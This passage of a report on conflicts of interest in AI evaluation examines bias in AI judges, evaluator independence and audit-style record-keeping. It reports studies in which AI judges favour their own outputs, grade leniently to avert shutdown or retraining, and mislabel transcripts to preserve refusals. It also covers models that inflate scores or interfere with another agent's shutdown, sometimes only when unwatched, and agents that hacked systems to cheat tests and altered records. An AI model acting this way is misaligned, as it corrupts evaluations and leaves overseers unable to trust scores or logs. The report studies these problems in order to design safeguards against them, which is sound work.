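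*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a test of AI agents in several languages, found that AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases and tended to be more lenient. A judge that is too lenient with every model favours no developer, but it can still let a dangerous model pass.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also preferred them more strongly. A basic problem with early studies like this one is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

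Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to correct for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, people rated all 5,364 answers, and the same nine models then acted as judges. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation for each judge:

judge's score = δ + β × (human score) + γ × (own answer) + λ × (answer from the same family) + error

Here δ is a judge's general leniency, and β is how closely it follows the human ratings. γ is its bias towards its own answers, and λ is its bias towards those of other models in its family, such as an older GPT model when GPT-4o is the judge. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own answers and those of other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The human raters often disagreed about fine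 distinctions, so the correction is imperfect, and γ may still include some real differences in quality.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a larger problem with how researchers measure a judge's bias toward its own answers. Researchers usually look at cases where the judge's own answer was worse and count how often it still voted for that answer. But the judge got these questions wrong, so it may also be bad at judging anyone's answers to them, and some of its votes for its own answer may be guesses rather than bias.

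They therefore added a control. For each question, they replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer and asked the judge to vote again. Only the difference between the two votes counts as a tilt. They applied the control to 37,448 comparisons, rebuilding four earlier studies. These included the 2024 work on summaries and *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which had already corrected for quality by using other models' verdicts as a reference.

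| Judge | Test | Average chance of voting for its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
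| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

On average, the control explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The 2024 finding on summaries did not hold for either OpenAI model, since both chose other models' losing summaries more often than their own. But some genuine self-preference remained in some cases, mostly among larger models. The two largest excesses in the table are based on only 50 and 58 questions, because strong models answer few questions incorrectly.

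More recent judges favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave 12 judges yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as "contains no commas" or "this code passes test 14". They counted how often each judge passed an answer that had failed, and divided the rate for its own failed answers by the rate for failed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

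| Judge | Instructions (IFEval) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Medical advice (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 judged code correctly 97% of the time, even though its ratio was 20. It rarely passed other models' faulty code, so even a modest error rate on its own code produces a large ratio. A model that misreads a problem while writing code will also tend to misread it while checking. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias toward a judge's own output persists after they control for difficulty and the judge's quality. Most of the ratios for instructions were too close to 1 to rule out chance.

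The medical test has no program to check answers, so the reference was a majority vote of judges from five model families. Self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. Leading models' scores often differ by less than that. A majority vote of several judges reduced this bias but did not remove it.

### Models trained on the judge's answers

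Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older or larger one. If that model, or a close relative, later judges the new one, it may reward habits the new model learned from those answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. Bansal and Maini's simulation of two data companies used the same design on a smaller scale.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, which gave every teacher its own "student". The students then competed in pairs on two public sets of questions, with the teachers as judges. If a student wins a share *w* of contests when its own teacher judges and *v* when the other teacher does, its leakage is

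(*w* − *v*) / (*w* + *v*)

and the pair's score is the average for the two students. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6%. That is what you would get if each student won about 62% of contests before its own teacher and 38% before the other.

The formula is the same as Bansal and Maini's "self-bias", so it also can't show which of the two judges is biased. The effect was also missing from one of the three pairs, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which scored −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students.

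The better evidence comes from weakening the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

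The tilt barely shrinks after an extra generation of training, so a register that listed only a model's immediate teacher would miss much of the problem. The low figure in the last row may be partly due to older, weaker judges, and the whole table comes from the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, where the effect was strong. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

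The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' writing. Their accuracy on a yes-or-no question ranged from 30% to 53%, so a judge's answer about whether it is related to a model would be useless as a declaration of interests. A small classifier did much better, naming the right teacher out of three for 82.4% of answers. Much of the signal is in the style, since leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style.

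### What the judge reads besides the answer

A judge's prompt may reveal who wrote the answer or what will happen as a result of the score. Either can change the verdict.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and the same models rated the sets from 1 to 7. When the judges did not know who had made a set, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and severity and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. In a second test, the researchers labelled each set as either "your own selection" or "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled "your own selection", by about 0.4 points on average, whether or not the label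 was true. An assessor can avoid this bias by leaving the author's name out of the prompt.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges grade differently when told what their scores will lead to. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four prompts. One prompt mentioned no consequences, and the others each added one sentence, saying that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of people. The largest change was in a set of subtly harmful answers, where DeepSeek-R1's share of "unsafe" verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3% under the release prompt, a difference of about 15 verdicts out of 150. DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge whose settings allowed random variation, but the other two also became 4 to 7.3 percentage points more lenient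 on those answers, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, but a keyword search of 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences. A reviewer would therefore have found no sign of the cause in a complete transcript of the judge's reasoning, but would have seen it at once in the judge's prompt.

In an experiment with Anthropic's models, the consequences of the label did appear in the judges' reasoning. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an order on ethical grounds. The orders concerned mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of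 the prompt, the researchers said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse. In another, they said that the label "compliant" would discourage refusals instead.

| Judge | Wrong labels when the truth would discourage refusals | Wrong labels when the effect was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

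The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both columns, so the stated use of the label must have caused the difference. With no sentence about consequences, Mythos Preview was wrong 27.8% of the time, mostly because it treated an ethical refusal as obedience to some higher rule. A stricter definition of "compliant" cut its errors in the first column to 6.7%, but it then usually declined to give a label. When "decline to label" was a permitted answer, Claude judges mostly chose it, but several still gave wrong labels in up to 26.7% of calls.

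Judges from other developers were wrong in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls when a truthful answer would discourage refusals. This doesn't show that they are more reliable than Claude judges in general. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and all the refusals came from a Claude model. A search for topics that sway GPT or Gemini might have found error rates similar to Claude's. The closest human parallel is an ideological stake, and a declaration of shares or employers would reveal neither.

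#### Do models protect other models?

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether a model would overrate another to save it from shutdown. In one scenario, an agent scored 20 answers by a second agent, which would be shut down if its score fell below a threshold. The answers were bad enough to fail. The scoring agent was not told to protect the second agent, but it could read a history of their work together. All eight models tested protected the other agent in at least some scenarios, by inflating scores or interfering with the shutdown in other ways, at rates of up to 99%. The effect was stronger when the history was friendly. The researchers, quoted in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), said that "peer-preservation" is only a label for the behaviour and implies no consciousness or genuine intent.

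*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same direction of effect in most scenarios but not always the same size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some Gemini 3 Flash results differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, their results also differed from their published ones. Google may have changed the model without changing its name.

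The replication also replaced the second agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, and it fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that judges become lenient when a low score would have serious consequences. Under either explanation, the assessor should keep the consequences of a score out of the judge's prompt where possible, and save the whole prompt so that a reviewer can check it.

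### Models that work on their own tests

A model can also influence its evaluation by writing or repairing the test software. Anthropic reported an example in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Staff who were short of time had used the model, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software for its own evaluations. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's warning that a misaligned model could "influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the card, credits Anthropic with unusual openness but objects that it acknowledged the problem without resolving it.

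The disclosure does not suggest that Opus 4.6 distorted anything, but debugging involves many evaluation decisions. In the invented evaluation, someone had to decide whether the equipment caused twenty crashes, and a coding model asked to "fix the crashes" would be making that decision about itself. A sentence in a system card discloses only that a model did some of the debugging. A log of each change to the test code, with the model that wrote it and the person who approved it, would show which results each change could have affected. A second team could then rerun those tests with the old code.

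Interference of this kind has already been reported. In August 2026, OpenAI released a report on a series of incidents with its own agents. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), agents broke into parts of the company's internal systems to cheat on tests or gain more freedom of movement, and some models tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records of what they had done.

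An assessed model must not be able to write to the record about itself. Its account of a run can go into the log, but only as a statement by the model, alongside events that separate software recorded. The rule must cover every copy of the model, including any that helps engineers maintain the logging software. This is awkward for developers whose staff use the newest model for most of their programming. They could use an older model or a competitor's to work on the logging software, or have a person review each change.

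### What to record about an AI assessor

The log described earlier has an "actor" field, which can hold a model's name as easily as a person's. For an AI assessor, the name is not enough. Here is how a fuller entry might look if P-07 had chosen a judge for the invented evaluation:

| Field | Example | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and settings | Judge M-04, release of 23 April 2026, no randomness | Whether the same judge gives the same verdicts again |
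| Full prompt | Fingerprint of the text, with a copy in the confidential file | Whether the judge knew the author or the consequences |
| Relation to the assessed model | Same developer, earlier series; shared training data unknown | Whether to expect a tilt |
| Chosen by | P-07, 3 November 2026, 10:15; two other judges tried | Whether a person with a stake picked the judge |
| Access to the log | Can add verdicts; cannot edit or delete | Whether the judge could have changed the record |

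Some researchers already publish some of this information. *RedVox* (2026), a safety test for speech models, gives the exact version of its judge (GPT-5.5, dated 23 April 2026) and the full prompt. It also reports that OpenAI's content filter blocked about 300 of more than 62,000 items, leaving them unscored. Blocked items merit their own field in the audit trail, because a filter run by the judge's developer can remove exactly the worst answers.

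The relation field can be harder to fill in than it looks. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and used Claude as the judge so that no model would be judged by another from the same developer. To check Claude's verdicts, the researchers had GPT-4o rescore 250 answers, spread evenly over the five models. Two of those models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so about 100 of the answers went to a judge from the same family. Human reviewers also agreed closely with Claude, so a serious error is unlikely. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to count misbehaviour in their simulated workplaces, and it was also one of the models they assessed. Readers can work out these overlaps because both studies name their judges, but a relation field for each pair of judge and model would make them obvious.

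The "Chosen by" field matters because picking a judge is also an evaluation decision. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% across judges tested on the same set of questions. An assessor could try several judges and report the one whose verdicts it likes best, as a developer can with model variants on a leaderboard. The stake query would return the entry above because P-07 had a job offer, even if M-04 were unrelated to the assessed model.

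### Is an AI's stake easier to record than a person's?

An AI judge is in some ways easier to check for bias than a human. A fixed version of a model does not get a job offer halfway through an evaluation, and the assessor can run it again. Nobody can ask P-07 to choose the scoring rules a thousand times, with and without the offer, but an assessor can routinely run this kind of comparison on an AI judge. If the judge passes about half of all answers, the assessor needs about 1,570 answers from models related to the judge, and as many equally good ones from unrelated models, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in pass rates. That is far fewer than the 18,240 verdicts that Gupta and colleagues collected. If the difference turns out to be large, the assessor can replace the judge easily and without offending anyone.

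But a measured tilt applies only to the task and model version tested. Llama 4 Maverick was more likely to pass failed code if it had written the code itself, yet it graded its own medical advice more strictly than other models'. The changed results for Gemini 3 Flash show that the judge may differ even when the same test is repeated. Some models may also grade differently when they are being checked. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes agents in Potter and colleagues' experiments that scored accurately when humans seemed to be watching and inflated the scores when they did not. An assessor who measures tilt with a test that the model can recognize might therefore underestimate it.

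The larger obstacle is that outsiders often can't find out how two models are related. A human assessor knows who employs them and can be penalised for lying about it, but a judge model's account of its own ancestry is unreliable, and most developers do not disclose their training data. The company that trained the assessed model knows which other models' answers went into it, but it also has a stake in the result. Li and colleagues' classifier suggests that outsiders could partly check for a relationship, although it had only three possible teachers to choose from and each student had learned from just one. Real models are trained on many sources, including web pages containing other models' text. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, so there may be no completely unrelated judge.

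An outside assessor should therefore write "unknown" in the relation field unless the developer has supplied the lineage, because the assessor can't support a claim of "none". The developer could give the assessor, in confidence, a signed list of the models whose output it used in training, much as a company gives its auditor a list of its subsidiaries. Without that list, the assessor can have judges from several model families score the same transcripts with names removed, send disagreements to a person, and publish how often the judges disagreed.

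## Which conflicts stay hidden however good the record is?

The invented evaluation could have the best log anyone could build, with the assessors signing every entry and a regulator holding the latest fingerprint, so that the regulator would notice if anyone rebuilt the chain. P-07 could still hide a conflict of interest without any technical skill.

### False entries and missing ones

P-07 wants the scoring rules to look as if they were chosen in advance. After P-12 chooses the ten networks, P-07 makes a few practice runs on a private laptop and learns that the model often breaks in, that runs often crash, and that the test's builders left a password file behind. P-07 then signs an entry fixing both scoring rules, gives the reason as "usual practice, no results seen", and sends the fingerprint to the regulator before the first official run. This procedure is supposed to prove that the rules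 were set before anyone saw results. The time and signature are genuine, but the stated reason is a lie, which the hash chain preserves along with the rest of the record.

One advantage of that permanence is that P-07 cannot reword the entry if a colleague finds the practice runs a year later. An auditor might find them sooner by checking the developer's usage log. Frontier models normally run on the developer's own machines, so that log would show more runs than the assessor's. But the developer has little reason to volunteer the log when its model has passed.

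Conversations leave no second log to compare. If a manager at the developer mentions that the launch is on Friday and everyone is hoping for good news, the remark may affect the scoring rules without ever reaching the file. Apollo Research has had to agree terms for spoken evidence in its pilot at OpenAI, which puts six people inside the company for four months. Under those terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so the refusal leaves a trace. But the terms deal with evidence for Apollo's findings, and nobody would use them to document a casual remark like the manager's.

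A test that nobody runs leaves no entry in the log. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that researchers often share one rate-limited connection and soon hit its usage cap. These assessors have to drop some tests. Lack of time is a good reason to drop a test, but it can also be an excuse for avoiding the one most likely to embarrass the developer. Listing the planned tests in the log at the start would help, because the assessor would have to explain each deletion, but it would not reveal a test that the assessor never proposed.

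### Interests that nobody declares

In the register, an assessor who hides a job offer looks the same as one who never had an offer. Both leave a blank.

Honest people also leave the form blank when their stake falls outside its definition of a conflict. UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, tells the people who assess grant applications that they have a conflict if the applicant's organisation pays them more than £5,000 a year. Someone who earns £4,900 might reasonably stop reading there and declare nothing, although the same guidance also counts "any commercial, financial or pecuniary interest". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to license AI evaluators, describes a similar limit in AEF-1, which says evaluators should stand aside if they or their immediate family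 hold direct equity in the evaluated company. Shares held through an investment fund are not direct equity, so this rule does not cover them. An evaluator also has no way to inspect a spouse's brokerage account, and so may not know about shares that the rule does cover.

Outside sources can supply some of the missing information. Bak-Coleman found two assessors' past work for OpenAI on their own websites, but few people post their job offers or shareholdings online. The developer has better information, since it knows whom it employs, pays and hopes to hire. An evaluator could send it the assessors' names, ask for every match in its records, and compare the answer with the declarations. P-07's offer would probably come up within a day. The check fails if the evaluator and developer have agreed to keep quiet, as Epoch AI and OpenAI had about FrontierMath, or if the stake is in a rival company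 whose files nobody has searched.

### Stakes with no document behind them

P-07's job offer is documented, so a register can record it. If P-07 had no offer and only believed that the developer likes to hire people who have been easy to work with, the incentive would be much the same, but there would be no date to enter under "Held from". A register can cover job talks as well as offers, and METR disclosed such talks in its assessment of Anthropic, but an assessor can want a job for years before talking to anybody about it.

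Evaluators hope developers will invite them back. Kalkar and colleagues warn that when developers can choose among evaluators, each evaluator has a reason to be lenient. They compare this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency went to another. An agency's accounts would show the fees it had earned but not its fear of losing future ones. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic could remove them, so nobody would need to make a threat. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is some evidence that this knowledge has not silenced them.

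Ideological stakes leave no document either. A form could ask assessors how dangerous they think AI is, but nobody could verify the answers, and many assessors would take the question as a political test. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have views and ask only that those views not decide the finding in advance. They also cite the worry that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same circles and think alike, which could turn the field into a "monoculture". If every available assessor shares a belief, comparing their results won't reveal the belief's influence.

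### Donors, spouses and former colleagues

Other stakes are documented, but in records several steps away from the assessor. In November 2026, Bak-Coleman published a map of the ties among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, AI companies, and the charities and billionaires that fund the field. Some names recur. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, is its former chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also signed the Forum's letter on embedded evaluators as co-founder of an AI underwriting company. Bak-Coleman allows for exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. He says that the map is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to make it, and he asks readers to report mistakes.

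METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges traces that money to Coefficient Giving, which funded the programme. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving tacitly expected the money to reach METR, but admits that he can't prove it. A register of METR's direct donors would list RAND but not Coefficient Giving or its ties to Anthropic.

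An engineer could make the stake query follow such chains by looking up each funder's funders, but the number of organisations reached would grow quickly. If every organisation has eight ties, the first step reaches eight organisations, the second up to 56 more, and the third up to 392 more. The chain from METR through RAND, Coefficient Giving and its funders to Anthropic has four links. A query that followed four links would probably flag most of the field, which would not help anyone choose an assessor.

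Bak-Coleman would rather judge the structure as a whole. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charities had a name like "Carboniferous Giving". The comparison is a good guide to public trust but a poorer guide to the direction of any bias, because oil investors would presumably want evaluators to find nothing, whereas donors in AI safety often pay people to look for danger. He expects some readers to reply that the donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. This only partly resolves the donors' conflict, because although they no longer get richer when the shares rise, the charity does, and it can then give more to evaluators.

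In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. According to METR, which investigated the incident, Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. If so, the stake query would return nothing. No register could show whether anyone expected the appointment earlier, and nothing in Curi's report suggests that the family tie affected the findings.

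### Could the field do without people who have ties?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judging what models can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also considers few outside organisations capable of rigorous and secure assessments. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies that build the models. METR, one of the best-known outside assessors, has about 35 employees by Gyges's account. If evaluators excluded everyone who had worked for a developer, taken a safety charity's money or married someone who had, very few people who know how to run these tests would be left.

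Replacement assessors would have stakes of their own. Some White House officials think the existing groups are too close to the leading companies. The alternatives Curi describes include contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients. Accenture now evaluates Anthropic's models, and Kalkar and colleagues report that it set up its evaluation practice in partnership with Anthropic. Replacing a METR assessor with a contractor might therefore swap a social or ideological tie for a commercial one and lose some expertise.

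However, developers help create the shortage of experts, because people learn to test frontier models by working with them, and developers control who gets access. The shortage also doesn't justify leaving experts' ties to developers out of the register, since filling it in takes no expertise. Even a small team can usually find someone without a job offer from the developer to set the pass mark.

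### Decisions taken before the log begins

Before P-12 makes the first entry, someone has already chosen P-12's employer to do the evaluation and decided which model it will see and for how long. Anthropic announced in October that it was working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and published its criteria for evaluators, including expertise and independence. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic also decides who meets them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it invites outside experts partly to "foster trust" in its own testing. An evaluator who seemed likely to undermine that trust might not be invited, in which case there would be no evaluation and no log.

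An invited evaluator may also be free to set its own priorities only within limits the developer has set. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR chooses its own priorities at OpenAI, but the first phase covers a single training run, the company's largest yet using reinforcement learning (training by reward).

Donors influence which tests exist. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for better tests of what models can do, including tests that could "rule in (not just rule out) serious risks". It published its reasons, and the gap it described was real. But an assessor who later picks one of these tests inherits the donor's priorities without making any decision that a log could record.

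Contracts can stop an evaluation from starting. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, describes an AI start-up that offered a licence to a prominent law school that has its own experts on AI governance. The terms prohibited any "test or review" of the product.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied such arrangements in twelve African evaluation projects and in three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. They distinguish control over the design, meaning what to test and how to score it, from control over the resources, meaning computers, data, money and access to models. Four of the African cases show the range:

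| Project | Control of the design | Control of the resources | African evaluators' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test in many languages (Kenya's role) | Outside Africa | Outside Africa | None |
| Joint test of AI agents (Kenya's role) | Shared | Outside Africa | Minimal |
| AfroBench, a benchmark in 64 African languages | African-led | Outside Africa | Partial |
| Sunbird AI, speech recognition | African-led | African-led | High |

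In the test of AI agents, AI judges often disagreed with human reviewers and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. The institutes leading the exercise ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own tools. A complete log would correctly record that Kenyan staff wrote the tasks, but it would not show whether they could have rerun the test if they had doubted the scores.

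Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. They also can't tell from documents whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada has no recorded model runs either, though it is a rich country. They class a charity's grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the charity can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, whereas on Bak-Coleman's map the same grant would be a tie.

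Developers could start the log earlier by recording which organisations they considered, what access each one asked for, and what access it got. Legislators have also begun to address how evaluators are chosen. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separately governed fund choose, assign and pay the evaluators, which would take the choice away from the developer. Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, which works in AI evaluation, so the proposal could bring her company business.

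### Biased judgements and unsound ones

A flagged entry doesn't show that the job offer changed P-07's choice of scoring rules. To learn more, a reviewer could describe the crashes and the password file to a dozen assessors who have no such offer, hide the totals, and ask them to choose the rules. If ten agreed with P-07, the offer probably made little difference. If none did, the choice would look much worse, though P-07 might still have had an honest reason.

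A result can be wrong even if its log has no flagged entries. An honest team with no stake in the result may pick networks whose solutions were in the model's training data, and every entry in its log will still be true. Some risks also have no settled methods of measurement, including the risk that AI systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies report results on benchmarks of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

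Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their analysts, by giving them cases whose answers the organisers already know, mixed into routine work where possible. An outside body could plant a weakness in a model and see whether the evaluators find it. This would measure their skill directly. If some evaluators had a stake in the model passing, the test might also show whether they missed more weaknesses than the others.

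### What recording costs

To catch a conflict like the one involving Andy's sister, a register has to ask everyone about their relatives. Gyges would hold evaluators to the standard he describes for accountants, who would normally count as conflicted if they had dated or lived with someone they were auditing. To enforce that standard, an evaluator would have to record the past relationships of everyone on the team, including details about former partners who never agreed to take part. It could let only a reviewer bound by confidentiality read the register, but the public would then have to trust the reviewer.

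Naming assessors also exposes them to retaliation. A log that shows who set a lenient pass mark also shows who insisted on a strict one, and the developer may be that person's next employer. Staff codes hide names from the public, but the developer has usually met the team. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. Neither protection would help an assessor whom the company later quietly declines to hire. An outside body could withhold the individual votes for several years and publish only the count, but this would delay any search for conflicts among the voters.

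People who expect a lawyer to read an entry tend to write it for the lawyer. P-07's reason for the scoring rules might become "in line with accepted methodology", while the real discussion went unrecorded. Stricter recording could then leave less information about the close calls, where a stake matters most. Kalkar and colleagues have a related fear that evaluation will become a lucrative business and firms will reduce it to streamlined checklists.

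In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that much auditing in Britain had become a ritual that reassured people without telling them much about the work. Auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not inspect everything, so they inspected the organisation's own controls, such as whether a procedure existed and whether the right person had signed the form. Some organisations had a few staff satisfy the auditors while everyone else carried on as before, which Power called decoupling. In others, the audit "colonised" the work, and people began to do whatever was easiest to audit.

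Either could happen in AI evaluation. A team might appoint a records officer who fills in everyone's reasons from a template. Or it might replace open-ended attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which are hard to log, with automated tests that produce simple scores. Power also observed that a failed audit usually leads to calls for more auditing. His argument rests more on concepts and cases than on measurement, so it doesn't show how often audits become rituals. Some dull fields are worth having, as the missing line about FrontierMath's funder showed. But before adding a field to the log, an evaluator should ask who will read it and what that person could do with the information.

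### How many conflicts reach someone who can act?

The percentages in this illustration are invented. An evaluation involves ten conflicts of interest, and some drop out at each stage:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Conflicts left |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict exists | | 10 |
| It fits the definition on the form | 70% | 7 |
| The assessor declares it | 80% | 5.6 |
| The log links it to a decision | 90% | 5.04 |
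| Someone able to act reads it | 50% | 2.52 |

Most conflicts get through each of the first three stages, but only about 2.5 of the ten conflicts reach a person who could do something about them. Perfect logging would raise that number only to 2.8. It would rise to 3.15 if assessors declared every conflict that fitted the definition, and to 3.6 if the definition missed nothing. If someone with authority read every linked conflict, it would double to about 5. Signatures, anchors and Merkle trees mainly improve logging, the stage where improvement would help least in this example.

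The calculation treats all conflicts as equally serious. People have more reason to hide a stake that would disqualify them than one that would not, so the missing conflicts may well include the worst. Counting declared conflicts is also a poor way to compare evaluators. Suppose a second organisation differed only in that its staff declared 40% of the conflicts that fitted the definition. About 1.3 of its ten conflicts would reach the reader, so it would look half as conflicted as the first organisation because its staff were less honest.

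## How does conventional auditing record its judgements and police its auditors?

Accountants have faced a version of P-07's problem for over a century. A company that sells shares to the public must hire an outside accounting firm to check its accounts, so the company pays the firm that judges it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, decides which accountants count as independent. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC supervises, writes auditing standards and inspects firms. Separate sets of rules cover the record of the audit work and the auditors' conflicts of interest.

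### What goes into the file

Financial auditors record their work in *working papers*, which include memos, schedules, letters and electronic files. The American standard for them, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, sets a test that AI evaluators could adopt almost unchanged. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it found and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work and when they finished, and who reviewed it and when.

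Entry 3 in the worked log would fail this test. It includes P-07's identifier, the time and the two scoring rules, but no reviewer and no reason for counting crashes as failures. P-07 could not fix this later just by explaining the choice in a meeting, because under AS 1215 an oral explanation alone does not count as evidence that auditors did the work properly.

The standard also requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their conclusion, so the first total of 27.5% would have to stay in the file beside the final 18%. A team member who disagrees with the conclusion should record the disagreement, and the file must show how the team resolved it. Auditors who inspect a sample of documents must record enough for someone else to find the same ones, for example, that they took every 40th invoice starting with number 452.

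After a firm releases its report, it has 14 days to assemble the final file. After that, nobody may delete anything from the file until the retention period ends, seven years after the report. Staff may still add documents, but each must show the date it was added, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason. The limit used to be 45 days. The PCAOB shortened it first for the largest firms and then, for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, for everyone else. Bramwell writes in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that one aim was to leave less time for improper changes. A revision of AS 1215 that takes effect on December 15, 2026 changes only a cross-reference and a few words.

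Most other countries use or adapt the international standard, ISA 230. The two differ mainly in their deadlines:

| | United States (AS 1215) | International (ISA 230) |
|---|---|---|
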